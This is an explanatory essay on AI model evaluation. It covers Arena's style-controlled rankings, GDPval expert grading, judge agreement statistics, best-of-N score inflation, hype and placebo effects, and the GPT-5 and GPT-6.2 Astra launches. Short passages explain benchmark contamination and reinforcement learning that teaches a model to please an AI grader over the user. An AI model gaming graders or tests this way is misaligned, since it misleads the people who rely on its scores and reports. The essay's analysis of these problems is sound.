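The regression estimates the βs along with the scores, which then show how the models would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting. Length mattered most, with a coefficient of 0.238 in LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, compared with 0.029 for headings. One unit of extra length, on the scale of the regression, multiplied the odds of winning by e^0.238 ≈ 1.27, or about 41 Elo points. Once LMArena controlled for style, emoji and cheerful tone together, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

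A long answer might win because voters like length or because it contains more useful information, and the regression can't separate these effects. If the extra information was useful, the correction penalises the model for including it. The right correction may also depend on the task. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena went back to the uncorrected formula for its search leaderboard in August 2025, after noticing that style affected search votes differently from ordinary chat votes.

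### GDPval: specialists judging work blind

In a blind comparison, the judge does not know which model produced which output. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, used this method to compare AI models with human professionals. It covers 44 occupations done mostly on computers, in fields such as law, nursing administration and journalism, drawn from nine of the largest sectors of the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work and supplied their own finished version of each. The tasks call for work such as spreadsheets, slide decks and legal documents, and take a professional seven hours on average.

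For 220 of these tasks, other specialists in the same occupation saw the request and background files, then ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. A single comparison took over an hour. Each model attempted each task three times, and three specialists graded each attempt, giving nine judgements per model per task.

The best of the seven models, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional's work in 47.6% of comparisons. It did especially well on formatting and layout, while GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that the public GDPval leaderboard lists both wins and wins plus ties, so anyone comparing two models has to check that both figures treat ties the same way.

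The graders may sometimes have guessed which model had produced the work, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. The tasks were also tidier than most real work, since each came with complete instructions and allowed no questions. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the instructions to about 42% of their length. It gained five percentage points when they told it to check its files and formatting carefully, so the graders were partly rewarding presentation.

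A ranking doesn't show how bad the losing work was, so the researchers asked more specialists to rate the work GPT-5 had lost with. About 3% of their ratings were "catastrophic", meaning the work would be harmful or dangerously wrong in real use, and about another 26% were "bad". The most common rating was that the work was acceptable but weaker than the human's. In 23% of cases, the new graders thought GPT-5's version was better.

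The scores were soon out of date. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.2 in December 2025, it reported that the model had matched or beaten the professionals in 70.9% of comparisons, again with human experts as judges. Artificial Analysis runs its own version of the test, and in June 2026 it ranked Claude Opus 4.8 first with 1890 points, followed by GPT-5.5. Those points are a relative rating and don't show the share of wins over professionals. A win rate against people also saturates once models win nearly every comparison. Patwardhan and colleagues suggest then replacing the human's work with that of a strong model. This would keep the test useful for ranking models, but it would no longer show how they compare with professionals.

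### How much do the judges agree?

Two GDPval graders who judged the same piece of work agreed 71% of the time, with half credit when one of them called a tie and the other did not. OpenAI's automated grader agreed with the human graders 66% of the time. These figures sound respectable, but two people tossing coins would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, allows for this:

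κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the share of cases on which two judges agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance if each voted at random in the same overall proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If both judges split their votes evenly between two options, p_e is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and 70% agreement gives κ = (0.7 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.4. If both judges prefer the human's work 90% of the time, chance agreement rises to 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and they would have to agree on 90% of cases to reach a kappa of 0.44.

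Patwardhan and colleagues did not report kappa, which they considered less suited to scores with three levels, though a weighted version can handle such scores. Under GDPval's half-credit rule, chance agreement is never below 50%, so 71% agreement corresponds to a kappa of at most 0.42. The real value is probably lower, because the graders nearly always rejected the weaker models' work. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of its comparisons. Ignoring ties, two graders voting at random in those proportions would agree 78% of the time. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, but chance would produce at least some of that extra agreement.

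The average of many judgements can be useful even when individuals agree only modestly, because random errors tend to cancel out. But people may also disagree because they want different things. Suppose half of a panel wants short answers and picks model A 90% of the time, while the other half wants long ones and picks model B 90% of the time. Two people from the same half agree 82% of the time and two from different halves only 18%, which averages out at 50%. Each model also wins 50% of the votes overall, so both overall figures are the same as if everyone had voted at random.

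One way to distinguish these cases is to give the judges some of the same pairs again a few weeks later. If they contradict themselves, they were probably guessing or careless. If they repeat their choices, their preferences are stable, and it makes more sense to report a separate result for each group. The judges' reasons also help separate mistakes from differences in preference. A grader who overlooked a wrong total in a spreadsheet would probably change her vote if someone pointed it out. But wanting the summary on the first page is not a mistake, even if a colleague preferred the full analysis there.

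### Public votes and expert prompts

Arena is much larger than GDPval and far less controlled. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a design in which a visitor to the website types any prompt, receives answers from two anonymous models, votes for one and only then learns the models' names. The prompts are always fresh and come from people who want an answer. But anyone can vote, and a visitor who asks a hard question may not be able to tell which answer is right.

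In November 2025 the site added an Expert leaderboard. According to LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories*, a language model reads each prompt, without the answers, and judges whether it probably comes from someone at the forefront of a field. About 5.5% of prompts qualify. Arena describes them on a help page as the work of "expert contributors", but the tagging doesn't check who wrote the prompt or cast the vote, so a student who pastes in an exam question on probability theory could qualify.

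Models' scores differ more on expert prompts than on prompts in general. The scores of the top 30 models covered a range of 84 points on expert prompts, compared with an average of 56 on equally large random samples of all prompts. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* gives an example from December 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 were almost level on general prompts, at 1460 and 1465, but on expert prompts Claude scored 1545 and Grok 1440. By the Elo formula, Grok would win 51% of their contests on general prompts, and Claude would win 65% on expert prompts.

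LMArena compared its expert ranking with GDPval's, since a wider spread doesn't prove that the votes are more accurate, and found the two largely consistent. Both put Claude Opus 4.1 at the top, and Grok 4 and GPT-4o at the bottom. They agree less in the middle, where Gemini 2.5 Pro came second on Arena among the models compared but finished behind three OpenAI models on GDPval. The comparison supports the expert ranking only modestly, because the reasoning settings of some models differed and several Arena scores were too close to separate.

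Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training AI, knows more about the voters in its own ranking, because they are its contributors and it has their résumés. The *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes this ranking, which uses Bradley–Terry and corrects for length, formatting and loading time. In *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026) took job titles from the résumés and analysed 108,176 comparisons. A voter's profession helped to predict which model they would choose, even after controlling for the topic of the prompt. On coding tasks, software engineers rated the Claude 4.5 models more highly than other voters did.

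With more than 100,000 votes, a statistically significant effect can still be small. Professionals also ask harder questions. Of the prompts in their own field, 51% from legal professionals and 61% from medical professionals were highly difficult. Lawyers and laypeople may therefore prefer different models for legal questions partly because lawyers ask harder questions. To separate the effect of difficulty from that of different needs, researchers would have to show both groups the same pairs of answers.

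### Publishing the best of several scores

A leaderboard can mislead even if every voter is honest and competent. In April 2025, the site's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that companies could test many unnamed versions of a model on the site and publish the score of only one. It counted 27 private versions from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025, but none from academic labs. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

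Choosing the best score inflates the result even if the versions are identical. Suppose a company submits N copies of a model whose true rating is 1200. Each measured score is 1200 plus a random error. If the errors follow a normal curve with standard deviation σ, the highest score will on average be

1200 + σ × m_N,

where m_N is the average maximum of N draws from a standard normal curve. It is 0.56 for two copies, 1.54 for ten and 2.00 for 27. The company has done nothing to improve the model, but it has picked the copy with the luckiest error.

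Against evenly matched opponents, σ is roughly 347/√n Elo points after n votes, or 11 points after 1,000 votes. If 27 identical copies of a model each received 1,000 votes, the top-rated copy would appear about 22 points too high. With 3,000 votes each, the overestimate would fall to about 13 points.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is ordinary statistical noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a company that can publish the higher score benefits from this noise.

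LMArena's stronger objection was about the size of the gain, which it put at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. This is close to the 14 points that the formula above gives. Singh and colleagues had simulated far larger gains, including one of about 100 points from only ten versions. A gain that large would require a σ of about 65, six times the error from 1,000 votes. LMArena pointed out that the researchers had chosen that spread themselves.

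In practice, the versions are rarely identical. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097. If the true differences between versions are about as large as the random errors, on average half of the winner's apparent lead is real. LMArena argued that helping companies find their best version is good, and that new votes soon remove the part of the lead that was luck. But new votes from the same public cannot remove an advantage that comes from suiting that public's taste, and that advantage may be of no use to a specialist.

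Singh and colleagues also objected that large companies collect far more of the site's prompts and votes, which they could use for training. They estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all the data. When they trained a small model without Arena data, it won 23.5% of the time on a related benchmark, ArenaHard. Its win rate rose to 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the training mix. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as its judge, so the gain might not carry over to human votes.

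The site has since changed several of its rules. In September 2025 it began marking the scores of privately tested models as "preliminary" until enough new votes come in after release, and removing votes from people whose voting patterns look arbitrary. It now keeps a public list of retired models. In May 2026 it corrected for two biases it had found in votes from longer conversations. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies.

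Singh and colleagues had also asked the site to publish every private score and to limit how many versions a developer can test at once, for example to three. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the policy in force in October 2026, contains neither rule. Developers may still test several versions, subject to the site's capacity, and they receive the results privately. Readers of the leaderboard do not learn how many versions a company tried, so they cannot tell how much of a new model's score is due to luck.

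## How far do names, publicity and expectations shape the verdict?

Arena hides the models' names until a visitor has voted, but experts who review a new release nearly always know which model they are using. Before trying it, they have usually seen its benchmark scores, its price and someone else's opinion of it. The resulting high expectations can make them judge the model more kindly or more harshly.

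### Two effects of a high expectation

Anchoring pulls people's judgements toward a number they have already seen, so a high number can make a rating kinder. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the best-known experiment on it in 1974. People watched a wheel of fortune that was rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

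Letting a wheel of fortune shift an estimate about the United Nations is a mistake because its number contains no relevant information, whereas a model's reputation can be useful evidence. Someone who has tried ten prompts is right to give some weight to what others found with thousands. Reputation can still mislead when it is wrong, or when readers treat a reviewer's verdict and the reputation that influenced it as two separate pieces of evidence.

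A separate idea explains why high expectations can also backfire. In 1980 the marketing researcher Richard Oliver proposed that satisfaction depends both on what people expected and on how far the result exceeded that or fell short. A simple version is

S = a + bE + c(P − E),

where S is a person's satisfaction, E is what she expected, P is how well the product performed in her eyes, and a, b and c are positive constants. The term bE works like an anchor, while c(P − E) is the effect of a pleasant or unpleasant surprise. Collecting the terms in E gives

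S = a + cP + (b − c)E.

Publicity that raises expectations without improving the product therefore raises satisfaction if b is larger than c, and lowers it if c is larger. Suppose two reviewers see the same performance from a model, but one expected a 9 out of 10 and the other a 5. The reviewer who expected a 9 ends up 0.8 points more satisfied than the other if b = 0.5 and c = 0.3, but 1.6 points less satisfied if b = 0.2 and c = 0.6.

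### Experiments with imaginary AI

Several research teams have told people that an AI was helping them when there was no AI. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, used word puzzles that supposedly adjusted their difficulty to each player. In their first experiment, people who believed the difficulty depended on their mistakes expected to do better than a group with no help, and afterwards thought they had. People who believed an AI was reading their stress through a webcam did not differ significantly from the group with no help.

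In the second experiment, 75 people solved puzzles with and without the imaginary AI webcam system. They expected to solve about 24 out of 40 with it and 21 without it. Afterwards they still rated their performance with it more highly, although they had solved 61% of the puzzles both times.

Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, tried to lower expectations instead. They asked 64 participants to say which of two letters had flashed on a screen, and told about half of them that the AI system had made earlier users perform worse and feel more stressed. Both groups still expected to do better with the AI. With it supposedly switched on, they also answered slightly faster (604 milliseconds against 611) and more accurately (90.1% against 89.4%). These gains are tiny, and practice alone made people 23 milliseconds faster in the second half of the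 session. Only 27 participants fully believed in the AI, and the effect on speed did not depend on how much people believed, which would be surprising if belief caused it.

The more recent *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026) tested 28 students with an ordinary computer mouse after telling them that AI was improving its movements. The students' expectations rose from 3.6 to about 5.6 on a scale from 1 to 7. But their speed, accuracy, and later ratings of workload and usability did not differ significantly from those for the plain mouse. In interviews, some still described the supposedly predictive mouse as smoother and faster. With only 28 people, the study could have missed a small effect.

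A label can also lower people's opinion of a model. Klesel and Messer (2026), in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, let 365 people choose between a large language model and a smaller, energy-efficient one. People who chose the efficient model were less satisfied and thought its answers were worse. Klesel and Messer call this a placebo effect, but participants picked their own model, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

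Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to a real release, reported in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*. They assigned each of 162 crowdworkers one of six models, three from OpenAI (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5) and three Claude models. Each person first read a page with a model's name, release year and scores for qualities such as reasoning. The page described the assigned model for a third of them, a stronger model from the same family for another third, and a weaker one for the rest.

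Before using the model, people who had seen the stronger model's page rated their model's intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 among people who had seen the weaker model's page. They then used the model to recreate a picture, write to an employer and invent funny phrases from sets of initials. Both groups' opinions became more realistic, but the gap never fully closed, even though people who had seen the stronger model's page were using weaker models on average, because the best model in a family could not be presented as a stronger one.

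The quality of the finished work depended on which model people actually used, and the description made no significant difference. Yet better work did not predict a better opinion of the model. People's opinions improved when the model met their expectations and when they had grown more confident in using it. The description also changed how people worked. On the initials task, those who expected a strong model sent more, shorter messages, while those who expected a weak one built on its suggestions more often. An expert who improvises prompts may likewise test a famous model differently from an obscure one.

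The participants were crowdworkers in a single session, and a language model graded their work. Its scores correlated only weakly with those of human graders (about 0.3), although the humans agreed with one another no better. The description influenced frequent chatbot users as much as everyone else, but using chatbots often does not make someone an expert. Morabito and colleagues also go too far when they conclude that the votes behind public leaderboards measure expectations at least as much as the models themselves, because they had no group that worked without a description and Arena's voters do not see the models' names.

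Flattery still helped after use in this experiment, so b was larger than c in the formula. A bigger letdown might make c larger. Kosch and colleagues describe an earlier video game study in which good reviews raised people's ratings if they enjoyed the game but lowered them if they did not.

### The launch of GPT-5

GPT-5 was the most famous disappointment of any model release. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, people were disappointed because the name led them to expect an advance as large as those of earlier numbered versions. GPT-2 was the first language model to write coherent paragraphs on a wide range of topics, GPT-3 could take on new tasks without retraining, and competitors needed a year to catch up with GPT-4.

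OpenAI had already released two models that could have been called GPT-5. One was GPT-4.5, which was much larger than GPT-4. In Understanding AI's view, OpenAI gave it the lower number in February 2025 because its performance was so disappointing. The other was o1, a model from September 2024 that reasons at length before it answers and was much better than its predecessors. Also in February 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-5 would be a system combining much of the company's technology, including o1's successor, o3. Anyone who read his statement closely had reason to expect a tidier product more than a new kind of model.

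Most people did not read it that way, and OpenAI gave them little reason to. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes months of teasing and then a live stream on 7 August 2025 that presented the model as a significant step towards AGI. VentureBeat reported that Altman promised the company's "smartest, fastest, most useful model yet".

Complaints began within hours of the launch. OpenAI had removed the older models from ChatGPT, and software now selected which version of GPT-5 answered each question. The changes disrupted some people's working routines, and some suspected that they were getting cheaper models than before. Others missed the warm manner of GPT-4o. A Reddit post that called the launch "the biggest bait-and-switch in AI history" received 10,000 upvotes. Within three days, Altman had announced that GPT-4o would return and that paying users would get more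 use of GPT-5's reasoning mode.

Experts disagreed just as sharply. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the release "phenomenal", while Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the industry, called it "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". Understanding AI's reviewer found it the most capable model he had used, but not the dramatic breakthrough that people expected from the name. Mowshowitz's *GPT-5* quotes Dave Kasten as saying that people in Washington who barely used AI were soon asking what would happen "now that GPT-5 is a failure".

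Three months later, Goedecke credited GPT-5 and its coding version, GPT-5-Codex, with ending Anthropic's monopoly on good coding agents. He found Codex slower than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but better at hard problems. This is one programmer's view, and people who missed GPT-4o's company were not thinking about coding.

### A small step and a large one

The index below uses real release dates but made-up scores to show how the same model can look like a small improvement or a large one.

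| Model | Released | Score | Gain over the previous row | Gain over GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 20 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| o1 | September 2024 | 44 | 14 | 24 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 55 | 11 | 35 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 60 | 5 | 40 |

A reviewer who had been using o3 would see a gain of 5 points, the smallest in the table, while one who remembered GPT-4 would see a gain of 40. The monthly rates are similar, at about 1.3 points over the nearly four months since o3 and about 1.4 over the 29 months since GPT-4, so GPT-5 is almost exactly on trend on this index. If OpenAI had released nothing between GPT-4 and GPT-5, GPT-5 would have looked like the leap people were waiting for.

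The change a user sees also depends on which version of GPT-5 answers. Suppose the quick version, which answered many everyday questions, scored only 38. Someone who moved to it from GPT-4o would gain 8 points, while someone who had used o3 for everything would lose 17.

### Misled or let down?

Mowshowitz thinks that people badly underrated GPT-5, in large part because of its name. He compares it with r1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. He considers r1 good but substantially behind the best models of the time. He argues that people overrated it because they had heard that it cost only six million dollars to train and because it came with an attractive app that displayed its reasoning. In his view, similar factors lowered opinions of GPT-5. People assumed that it had cost far more than it did, many judged it by the quick version instead of the reasoning one, and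 the most impressive recent advances had already appeared in o1 and o3.

He quotes others who compared the new models with older ones. Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, thought the jump in usefulness between April 2024 and April 2025 was bigger than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Peter Gostev compared a 2023 version of GPT-4 with current models and struggled to find any interesting task that the old model could do, and it refused to draw a pelican on a bicycle.

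There is also a good case that OpenAI earned the disappointment, because it picked the name and made the promises. Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, told the *Financial Times* that people had expected "something totally new" and didn't get it. In researchers' tests described in the same article, GPT-5 consistently placed in the middle, though it was cheap and quick for its quality. Mowshowitz replies that these judgements were about the version for ordinary users, but that was the version most people had. Altman said that OpenAI could have built another giant model but had chosen to keep down the cost of running this one. Users who lost a model they relied on would have had a grievance whatever the new one was called.

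The disappointment was a fair verdict on the launch and on OpenAI's promises, but it was poor evidence that AI progress had stalled, since much of the progress since GPT-4 had come out under other names. Willison later picked November 2025, only three months after the launch, as the turning point for coding agents. It is harder to say how much of the bad reception was due to the number 5. Testing that would have required giving reviewers the same model under another name, as Morabito and colleagues did with crowdworkers.

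### Voting without the names

Blind tests can hide a model's name from the people judging it, and people ran several on OpenAI's models in 2025. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, ran the best-known one on X just after the launch of GPT-4.5 in February. For each of five prompts, he posted one answer from GPT-4 and one from GPT-4.5, both unlabelled, and let anyone vote. According to *GPT-4.5* (2025), an article on Investing.com, the newer model won only the first prompt, a scene in which GPT-4.5 makes fun of GPT-4, with 56% of the votes. It got 43% for a stand-up routine about OpenAI, 35% for a new literary genre, 35% for a poem about a retired search engine and 36% for the to-do list of a black hole with impostor syndrome. Karpathy was surprised, because he had found GPT-4.5 better in subtle ways such as tone, cadence and creativity.

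The voters were whoever saw the posts and cared to answer. However many there were, they judged only five pairs of answers, all of them creative or comic. If each model were equally likely to win each prompt, GPT-4.5 would win at most one of the five with probability

(1 + 5)/2⁵ = 6/32 ≈ 19%.

Even if GPT-4.5 would win 60% of all such prompts, it would do this badly in about 9% of polls like this one. More votes would measure the popularity of those ten answers more precisely, but finding out which model usually writes better would require more prompts. The poll is good evidence that the improvement in short comic writing was not obvious to the public, and weak evidence that GPT-4.5 was worse.

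Some of GPT-4.5's admirers replied that the voters had no taste. On three prompts, though, almost two-thirds of the voters preferred GPT-4's answer. If they couldn't tell good writing from bad, they should have split about evenly, so they were reacting to something in the text. They may have liked a more obvious joke or a more regular rhyme. If so, their taste differed from that of the admirers, who would still have to show that their own is better.

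A fair test of whether people with better taste prefer GPT-4.5 can't count liking the model as proof of taste. It would choose the judges in advance for some other reason, such as editing poetry or writing comedy for a living, and have them judge many unlabelled pairs twice, some weeks apart. If they consistently chose GPT-4.5 while the public did not, the claim would have real support. Karpathy's opinion can't settle the matter, because he knew which model he was reading. But he had also used the model for more than five prompts, and may have noticed something that the poll was too small to show.

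OpenAI's own testers did prefer the new model to GPT-4o, with win rates of 56.8%, 63.2% and 57.0% on three sets of queries (*Introducing GPT-4.5*, 2025). These rates correspond to Elo leads of about 50 to 95 points, and mean that the testers still preferred GPT-4o in roughly two cases out of five. The announcement doesn't say how many "human testers" there were or whether they knew which model had written each answer. They compared GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o, while Karpathy compared it with GPT-4 on different prompts, so both results could be right. In both comparisons, any improvement was modest, at least for people reading single answers.

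In August, an anonymous developer built a website that compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o. Visitors chose between unlabelled answers over 5, 10 or 20 rounds and then learned which model they had favoured. VentureBeat reported that a slight majority of the people who posted their results had preferred GPT-5. Nobody knows which model the other visitors preferred, and people who got a surprising result may have been keener to share it.

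The developer had told both models to give short answers without formatting, because their usual style would have revealed which was which, and had used GPT-5 without its reasoning mode. This hid the models' identities well, but it also removed some of the warmth that GPT-4o's admirers missed and the reasoning that programmers praised. The results can show that many people did not dislike GPT-5's plain, short answers in themselves, but they provide little evidence about long conversations or hard problems.

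One person's result is also weak evidence of a preference. Someone who has no preference and picks at random over 20 rounds has about a 50% chance of choosing one model or the other at least 12 times. Over five rounds, one of the two always comes out ahead. Quite a few people who announced that they had preferred GPT-5 without realising it may have had no preference.

### Claims, favours and loud opinions

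Companies have every reason to try to influence reviewers before a launch, but it is harder to show that they succeed. The best evidence concerns how a model is described. Morabito and colleagues varied the description at random, and people's ratings changed with it. No comparable experiment has used experts or a chief executive's actual claims.

Such claims may affect what reviewers look for as well as how much they expect. Altman warned that GPT-4.5 "won't crush benchmarks" and said it felt like talking to a thoughtful person. Much of the debate that followed was about humour, tone and taste, perhaps because he had directed reviewers to those qualities or because they were the model's strengths. GPT-4.5 still received disappointed reviews despite his warning about benchmarks, though it also cost developers $75 per million input tokens, compared with $2.50 for GPT-4o. The *GPT-4.5* article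 concluded that few people denied the improvement but most thought it wasn't worth the price.

Companies also choose the examples and testimonials they publish. OpenAI's announcement showed how two models answered someone who had failed a test. GPT-4.5 offered sympathy in a few lines and asked what the person needed, while the other model gave six numbered pieces of advice. The example shows that GPT-4.5 can be more tactful, but not how often. Testimonials have the same weakness. If 40 companies try a model and only ten like it, the developer can still publish ten glowing quotations, and readers can't tell what the other 30 companies thought.

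Early access is a more personal favour, and it gives a reviewer a reason to be kind. She gets the model before the public and can publish on launch day, when interest is highest, but the developer can leave her out next time. Praise from early testers isn't enough to show whether they are actually kinder. Willison, who had early access to GPT-5, said that he had not yet spotted a single hallucination (an invented fact) in his own use, which is favourable but also specific enough for others to check. He has also published less flattering results, including after his early access to Claude Opus 4.5.

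Researchers could look for bias by comparing early testers' verdicts with those of equally experienced reviewers who had to wait, and then with both groups' opinions a few months later. A gap would not by itself prove that early access had swayed the testers, because developers may invite people who already like their models. The published reviews would then be too positive even if every reviewer was honest. Readers can at least expect reviewers to disclose their ties. Platformer's column on GPT-5, for example, opens with the disclosure that the columnist's boyfriend works at Anthropic.

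Launch day also rewards strong opinions, though the evidence is mostly anecdotal, like the Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, and nobody has measured how a milder post would have done. Press coverage can also drop the qualifications from moderate opinions, and the example here is clearer. Mowshowitz reports that the *Financial Times* first quoted only one sentence from the policy researcher Miles Brundage, which said that people would naturally focus more on applications as AI became useful, and left out his next point, that the technology was still advancing very rapidly. The newspaper later added that point, but most readers had probably seen the shorter version by then.

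Readers learn almost nothing about a particular model from a critic who would say after any release that progress has stalled, or from an enthusiast who finds every new model astonishing. According to Goedecke, Marcus has treated five different releases, among them GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, as proof that progress had stalled. Verdicts from such commentators become informative when they break the pattern. Goedecke makes a similar point about benchmark scores. He is fairly confident that big companies won't release a model unless they can show that it beats its competitors on some tests, so having some winning scores at launch is no reason to think that a model is unusually good.

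## Why can a model score higher and feel no better, or the reverse?

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026 to replace a model that was less than three months old. It ranked at or near the top of several composite tests. According to 极客公园's *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), a Chinese report on the launch, it scored 62 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, behind Fable 5.2 (65) but ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon (60). The average task cost $4, compared with $26.54 for Fable 5.2. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked Astra first on GDPx, a set of 206 very hard professional tasks from the research firm SemiAnalysis, with a score of 19.3% compared with 16.4% for Fable 5.2.

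Several early testers thought the model was terrible. 极客公园 reports that the entrepreneur Matt Shumer called it basically unusable eight minutes after the launch. Mollick found it unstable and strange, and said it was OpenAI's first frontier release since GPT-4.5 in which he saw no clear advance. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*, lists recurring complaints that Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol got stuck in unproductive loops, gave up on tasks too early and wrote needlessly confusing summaries. A user who can't follow a model's summary has to inspect the work itself, which takes longer the more work the model has done. A benchmark that scores only the finished work would miss this problem.

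The programmer Theo Browne called GPT-6.2 Astra OpenAI's worst release ever. According to 新智元's *OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批“史上最差”，内部员工连夜弃用* (2026), he tried it on his rewrite of the software behind the programming language TypeScript, which had already cost him more than $300,000 in model fees. Seven days of work brought no progress. But he also thought Astra was an excellent reviewer that found problems other models missed, that it occasionally came up with a brilliant solution, and that it was world-class at 3D work and games. 数字生命卡兹克's hands-on review, *深度实测GPT-6.2 Astra，OpenAI在偏科的道路上越走越远了* (2026), rated it strong at reviewing code but weak at planning, communication and taste. Another hands-on review, 爱范儿's *GPT-6.2 Astra刚发布即遭大量差评，实测后我觉得它有点冤* (2026), considered the many bad reviews a little unfair.

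Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI replied that the company had made substantial changes in the three or four days before launch, and that some reviewers had missed them. Shumer may well be one of those reviewers, since he could hardly have tested the released version in eight minutes. But ten days later, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, still found the feedback mostly negative. Altman had also conceded at launch that OpenAI had more work to do to make the models "nice to work with". Shumer doesn't seem to have a grudge against the company, either. In September, he recommended the previous model to almost anyone in *My GPT-6 Astra Review* (Shumer, 2026), partly because it answered in plain English.

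### Saturation and training towards the test

Once a model gets a perfect score on a benchmark, its successor can't score higher, even if it is much better. 新智元 reports that Astra was the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games meant to measure how efficiently a system learns something unfamiliar. On the 25 public games, it needed 64.1% fewer actions than the human baseline.

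Differences just below the maximum are also hard to interpret, because some of the remaining tasks may be faulty. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes one of the best-known coding benchmarks, a set of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects, and labels it flawed. A program scores a model's solution by running tests on it. OpenAI points out that the projects' developers wrote such tests to check one particular change, so the tests can reject a working solution that takes a different approach.

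Suppose that 30 of the 500 problems have tests that require a detail missing from the problem description. An excellent programmer would then score about 94%. A model trained on the original solutions could score 100%, gaining the extra six points by reproducing those solutions from memory. In February 2026, OpenAI cited both leaked solutions and badly designed tests when it argued that SWE-bench Verified no longer measured frontier coding ability (Baker, 2026, *Passing tests are not enough*).

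Developers can also train towards a test without using its answers. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training strengthens the behaviour that earned high grades. If the grader checks only whether the code runs, training does not encourage readable reports. If another AI grades the reports, the model may learn to write whatever that AI grades highly.

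Mowshowitz thinks Astra is very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted. Kan and colleagues blame its unpleasantness on very heavy reinforcement learning combined with poor data for the training stage in which a model imitates sample answers. Both explanations fit the complaints, but they are guesses by people outside the company.

### Averages and missing qualities

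A composite score can rise while one of its parts stays flat or falls. Astra came second on Artificial Analysis's overall index, but 爱范儿 reports that it only matched its predecessor on the firm's coding-agent index, and that Sol dropped by three points. Kan and colleagues also call Astra bad at software engineering, even though it leads their overall ranking. Browne tested it on a programming project, the kind of work where these tests show little or no improvement.

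The lead on GDPx may itself depend heavily on one field. The benchmark covers 11 fields, from chip design to law. Mowshowitz quotes SemiAnalysis as saying that the biggest jump was in alignment (roughly, whether an AI acts as people intend), where Astra scored 37.6% and Fable 5.2 scored 9.3%. If all 11 fields counted equally, alignment alone would add

(37.6 − 9.3) / 11 ≈ 2.6 points

to Astra's lead over Fable 5.2, and the whole lead is only 2.9 points. A chip designer would have little reason to notice it. Much of the gain came from tasks in healthcare and insurance in which Astra asked for permission before acting, a habit that some users may even find annoying. However, Kan and colleagues also published a ranking that leaves out alignment, cybersecurity and biology and gives part marks in law and finance. OpenAI comes first in that one too, so the lead does not rest on alignment alone.

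Some qualities don't enter the average, and clear communication is the most important of them here. Shumer liked GPT-6 Astra's plain English because it made managing several agents at once easier. Suppose an engineer receives 12 reports a day from her agents. If her old model's reports take five minutes each to understand and a new model's confusing ones take 15, switching would add two hours to her day. She would be right to prefer the old model even if the new one did slightly better work on every task.

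A model's output may improve without helping its user get more done. Ronacher (2026), in *Astra for Coding*, called GPT-6 Astra incredibly impressive, but felt that AI engineering demanded ever more effort without improving output. He compared it to farming that yields more per square metre but no more per farmer. If writing code takes 30% of a programmer's week, a model that halves that time saves 15% of the week, but the programmer may then spend the saved time reviewing the extra code.

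### Software maintainers and code that passed the tests

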